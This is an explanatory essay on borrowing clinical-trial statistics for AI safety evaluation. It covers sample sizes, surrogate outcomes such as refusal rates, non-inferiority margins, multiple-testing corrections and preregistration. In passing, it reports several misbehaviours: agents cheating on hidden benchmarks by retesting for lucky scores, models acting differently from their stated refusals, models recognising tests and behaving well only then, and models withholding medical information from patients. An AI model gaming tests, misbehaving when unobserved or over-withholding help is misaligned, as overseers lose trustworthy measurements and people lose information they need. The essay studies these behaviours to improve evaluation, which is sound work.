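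The developer should also choose the held-out domains before training begins and look at the results on them as rarely as possible. Chen and colleagues stored their hidden benchmarks under a separate user account that the agents could not read, but 39 of the 1,601 methods still involved cheating. In two thirds of those cases, an agent tested the same model again to try to get a higher score by chance. People can do much the same unintentionally by trying several versions and reporting the best. Nikkumbh and colleagues guarded against this by registering their main predictions in advance. They already knew the result for one of their three seeds, so they counted only the other two as confirmation.

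The developer with 1,000 refusals could set aside long conversations, coding tasks and requests in Portuguese for testing before writing any training data. If the model then fails in Portuguese, the obvious remedy is to add Portuguese examples and retrain. Portuguese would then no longer be new to the model, so the developer would need another language to test the next claim about transfer.

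## What can and cannot be borrowed from clinical trials?

Drug companies and AI developers have a similar problem. Drug companies often test a drug on a few thousand patients and then sell it to millions. Medical researchers have rules for how many patients they need to support a claim, and they have learned from some bad failures which claims no number of patients can support. Many of these lessons also apply to language models.

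In a test of one finished model, the model corresponds to the drug and each test prompt to a patient. The 1,000 training examples correspond to steps in making the drug. Regulators inspect how companies make drugs, but they would not approve a drug based on the number of steps it took to make.

### Claim first, then sample size

Before recruiting anyone for a trial, researchers choose a primary outcome (such as death within a year), the smallest effect on it that would matter, and the analysis they will use. These choices determine how many patients they need. *Sample Size Calculation*, a glossary entry from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP), likewise ties the number to the trial's primary objective.

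Suppose 10% of untreated patients die within a year, and doctors would want a drug only if it cut deaths to 7% or less. A trial with 80% power then needs about 1,350 patients in each group. If only a cut to 5% would matter, it needs about 430 per group. According to the James Lind Library's *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials*, 80% power is the accepted minimum, and trials against a placebo often need 90%. At 90%, the 1,350 would rise to about 1,810. As late as 1937, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill discussed sample size in a famous book but admitted he didn't know how many patients a convincing trial would need.

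The developer in the invented example worked in the opposite order, running 500 prompts and then asking what claim they supported. "The model refuses harmful requests" is too vague to determine a sample size. Supporting the claim "The model fails on fewer than 0.1% of harmful single messages from this source" would take about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

### Phases and doses

Companies usually test a drug in phases. Phase 1 gives it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find doses they can tolerate. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients and narrows down the dose. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and phase 4 follows patients after approval. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) cites strict requirements for staged testing, which limit the risk to vulnerable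 patients. A developer can similarly release a model to a small share of users first.

In a dose-finding trial, different groups get different doses, and researchers measure both benefits and side effects. The benefit often levels off while the side effects keep getting worse, so the highest dose is seldom the best. Researchers can vary the amount of training data in the same way, measuring over-refusal as a side effect. In the experiment with preference pairs, for example, the model trained on the largest filtered dataset resisted nearly all attacks but also refused more harmless requests.

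If dataset size corresponds to the dose and each training run to a patient, a learning curve with one run per dataset size is like a dose-finding trial with one patient per dose. The comparison is imperfect because doubling a dataset may add kinds of example that the smaller one lacked, whereas doubling a dose only gives the patient more of the same substance.

### What 1,500 patients can reveal

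The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, has a guideline, *Population Exposure* (1995), on how many people should take a drug before approval. It covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. About 1,500 people should take the drug in all, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for at least a year.

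The table shows what trials with these numbers of patients can detect. The limits come from the rule of three, and the other columns give the chance that at least one patient has a side effect of the stated frequency.

| Patients | Upper limit if none has the side effect | Side effect in 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500, for any length of time | 0.2% | over 99.9% | 78% | 14% |
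| 600, for six months | 0.5% | 99.8% | 45% | 6% |
| 300, for six months | 1% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 100, for a year | 3% | 63% | 10% | 1% |

ICH expects trials to measure short-term side effects that occur in about 1% of patients, but not those that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000. It describes the choice of 100 patients for a year as largely a judgement, based on the chance of detecting a side effect and on what is practical.

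Seeing a case is also easier than showing the drug caused it. If 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack in the same period and the drug doubles that rate, a trial needs about 1,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. ICH notes that causes are harder to judge without a comparison group.

Most companies follow the guideline. *Number of patients studied prior to approval of new medicines* (2013) examined drugs approved in Europe, including 84 intended for long-term use. Of those 84, about 82% met the recommendation for six months of use and 80% met the recommendation for a year.

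Even a company that meets every recommendation will miss rare side effects. If a million people take a drug that seriously harms 1 in 10,000, it will harm about 100 of them, but there is an 86% chance that it harmed none of the 1,500 people in the trials, so monitoring has to continue after approval. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients for some drugs because it required companies to keep watching for side effects once the drug was on sale. For a language model, the equivalent is to check real conversations after release, as OpenAI did to test the predictions from its replayed conversations.

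The guideline's duration requirements are as useful to AI developers as its patient numbers. Some side effects appear only after months, so 1,500 people taking a drug for a week could not replace 100 taking it for a year. Similarly, 500 single messages can't replace a smaller number of long conversations or agent tasks. ICH also asks for more patients when animal studies or related drugs suggest a particular danger, or when the drug's benefit is small. A developer whose previous model attacked a real software project has a similar reason to run a much larger test for that behaviour.

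### When the outcome is only a stand-in

Sometimes the outcome that matters is rare or slow to appear, so researchers measure a surrogate outcome, something quicker to measure that they expect to predict it. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a famous example of this going badly wrong.

Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppress these beats looked like a sensible treatment. To test this, researchers gave survivors one or more of three drugs and kept the patients whose extra beats were suppressed, 1,727 of the first 2,309. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking the placebo. That is roughly one extra death for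 every 22 patients treated. The drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats and cardiac arrests, which they were supposed to prevent. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

The comparison included only patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate outcome. A trial ten times as large that measured only extra heartbeats would have estimated the suppression more precisely but missed the deaths. Extra beats predicted death in untreated patients, but that did not mean suppressing them would save lives.

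Refusal rates are a surrogate outcome too. People care about whether the model helps someone do harm, or does harm itself as an agent, but refusals are easier to count. Kaur applies to AI tests the medical rule that a surrogate supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population the claim is about.

There is good reason to doubt that refusals always prevent harm. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined models that can use tools and found that what they did with those tools did not always match their refusals in words. Its labels for such mismatches had a precision of 0.667, so about a third of the flagged cases were false alarms. In the replay of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, what the model said about an attack also differed from what it did. Refusing can also cause harm. *IatroBench* (2026) measured the harm models do by leaving out medical information, and all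 five models it could compare gave less information when a case came from a patient than when it came from a doctor. A test that counts only harmful instructions would score such an omission as safe.

The method used to detect refusals can also change a study's findings. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models directly and inside scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent or splits a task among several copies of it. Replacing the judge model with a simple search for refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

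A developer could check whether the refusal rate is a good stand-in for how a model acts by training several models in different ways, then measuring both their refusals and their actions in a realistic simulation. The refusal rate is useful if training that raises it also reliably reduces harmful actions. The sample size for this check is the number of differently trained models, not the number of prompts.

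### Showing that a new model is no worse

When a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the old one, the company often wants to show that it is about as good. Developers want to show the same about a new model that is faster or more capable. Finding no significant difference doesn't establish this, since a small test will usually find none.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption. The tester first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest loss that would be acceptable. If $d$ is the new model's rate of safe responses minus the old model's, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) writes the two hypotheses as

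$$H_0: d \le -\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: d > -\Delta$$

The new model counts as unacceptably worse until the data rule out a loss of $\Delta$ or more. The lower end of the confidence interval for $d$ must therefore be above $-\Delta$.

Suppose the old and new models each fail on 5 of 500 prompts. The measured difference is zero, but at 95% confidence the new model's failure rate could still be about 1 percentage point higher, which is twice the old model's rate. The new model would therefore pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 percentage points, but not one with a margin of 0.5. If both models' true failure rate is 1%, showing non-inferiority with the 0.5-point margin takes about 4,900 prompts per model for 80% power.

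So the result depends largely on the margin, and the right margin depends on the outcome being measured. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its margin for an AI model with the one used in CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. CAP-IT allowed a difference of 8 points and found a difference of 0.1, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. A margin of 8 points would be far too wide for a model that fails on 1% of harmful requests, because it would allow the new model to fail on 9%.

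Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, fixed their margin before running the test. They trained models to hold on to correct answers when another model argues against them, then tested whether accuracy fell by no more than 5 points after such a challenge. The interval for the change in accuracy was −1.5 to +6.1 points for the trained model, which passed, and −28.8 to −13.5 points for the original model, which clearly failed.

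A model can pass on one outcome and still get worse on another. One of the trained models, based on Qwen3-8B, kept its correct answer 88.9% of the time when a challenger wrongly disputed it, up from 53.3%. But when its first answer was wrong and the challenger was right, it ended with the correct answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. A developer who wants a model to accept correction would need a separate margin for that outcome.

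A poor test also makes non-inferiority easier to show. If every prompt is so obvious that even a badly trained model would refuse, any two models will look equally safe. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails on the model being tested, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers those odds by only a third. Kaur says developers often build such reference models but almost never report how often the attack works on them.

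Small permitted losses can also add up. If each new model may be half a point worse than the last, scores could fall 3 points over six releases without any model failing the test. Developers can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same old one.

### Many outcomes and plans made in advance

Suppose a developer tests a new model for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, each at the usual 5% significance level. If none of these behaviours has changed and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one test shows a significant difference ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

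A common remedy is Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of $m$ $p$-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Suppose the developer compares English with four other languages and gets $p$-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the developer can claim a difference in two languages, compared with three if every $p$-value were tested against 0.05. *Lumen-bench* used this correction to compare English with four languages.

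Holm's correction makes false alarms rarer but real differences harder to detect. This is useful when a developer claims improvements, but it is a problem when a developer is looking for harm. If the new model does worse on one of the 20 behaviours with $p = 0.01$, the result doesn't meet Holm's first threshold of 0.0025. It is still a good reason to run a larger test of that behaviour, and the developer can't conclude from the missed threshold that the new model is as safe as the old one.

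Corrections for multiple tests only work if readers know how many tests were run. Preregistration deals with this by having researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. Clinical trials have long had to be registered, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that AI experiments need it even more because another run costs so little. A model that fails on 0.6% of prompts has a 5% chance of passing a 500-prompt test with no failures. If the developer runs five such tests and reports only the best, the chance of reporting no failures rises to 23%.

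Researchers have even more choice in how they set up the experiment. In a simulation, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier. Depending on the version, models seemed to show a strong human-like bias, no bias, or the reverse bias. Under the proposed template, researchers would therefore report the exact model and prompts, and how many prompts they tried beforehand.

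Researchers can still change a registered plan, but readers can see what changed. The registered plan for *IatroBench* excluded empty answers, but the paper counted those from GPT-5.2 as harmful omissions. It reports that under the original plan, only five of the six models would have passed its threshold for harm, with $p = 0.08$ for GPT-5.2. Gringras registered a set of questions meant to measure sycophancy, realised that they measured knowledge about AI instead, and replaced them in a published addendum.

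### What evaluators have adopted so far

Official guidance now includes some of these ideas. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), on how to set objectives for automated tests of language models, run the tests and report the results. In July NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators, published *Best Practice* (2026), which advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to use power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items. However, it does not cover red-teaming, agent tests, the interpretation of results, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most claims about good behaviour depend on these.

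Preregistration is still rare. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues do not require it, and Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The few good examples include the Korean fine-tuning study and OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered four criteria for an average of three training runs and reported the released model separately. Li also disclosed that the released model was evaluated on test data that had already been used once.

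Carro, Burnell and colleagues found in *PREP-Eval* that some of the largest developers say very little in recent reports about why they chose particular tests, or whether they ran others and left them out. The paper compares developers' incentives with those of drug companies, which often hid evidence of side effects. Under its protocol, evaluators register a plan and later explain any departures from it.

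Some AI research uses randomised trials, in which people work with or without an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials and sets a strict threshold of $p < 0.005$ for new causal claims. These trials can show whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task, but they don't measure how often the model misbehaves.

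### Where the comparison fails

Trial patients come from a population that researchers can describe, such as adults who have had a heart attack, though volunteers tend to be healthier than the rest of that population. In a model evaluation, testers write the prompts, which may differ from what users choose to ask. Some users are hostile and will look for requests that the test missed, whereas most diseases don't adapt to get around a treatment, although bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug.

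A drug also acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Trials use blinding, or hiding who gets the drug, to keep patients' and doctors' expectations from affecting the results. Gringras blinded the judge model by removing signs of which system wrote each answer. Nobody has an equally simple way to hide a test from the model taking it. Suppose a model recognises 400 of the developer's 500 prompts as a test and always behaves well on those. Only the other 100 responses are evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.6% to 3%.

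Faults in a model are also easier to exploit than a drug's side effects. Once someone publishes a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, anyone using the same model can copy it, so the failure rate can rise sharply and quickly even though the model hasn't changed. If a drug harms 1 in 10,000 patients, the next patient's risk stays about the same after a journal reports the danger.

Trial results also stay relevant for longer, because a tablet made today contains the same substance as the one in the original trial, while developers often replace or retrain their models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the analogy imperfect both because of this speed of change and because people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about medical outcomes.

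In other ways, models are much easier to test than patients. A tester can give the same prompt to two models, or to one model many times, starting afresh each time, whereas a patient can't take the drug, return to exactly the same state and then take the placebo. Gringras put largely the same questions to six models in four set-ups, collecting 60,112 scored responses. Pooled across models, two of the three scaffolds changed safety scores by less than a preset margin of 2 points. With the third, which splits up tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on sycophancy while Llama 4 gained 18.8. Few drug trials could enrol enough patients to detect such differences in effect between groups.

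Testers can also provoke the worst outcomes in a closed simulation. A developer can let a simulated agent fail thousands of times to learn what causes the failures, whereas the heart researchers had to stop giving patients the drugs once the deaths became clear. A simulation also makes it easier to avoid surrogate outcomes. The developer can give the agent a copy of a company's files and check whether it deletes them, rather than count how often it says it won't.
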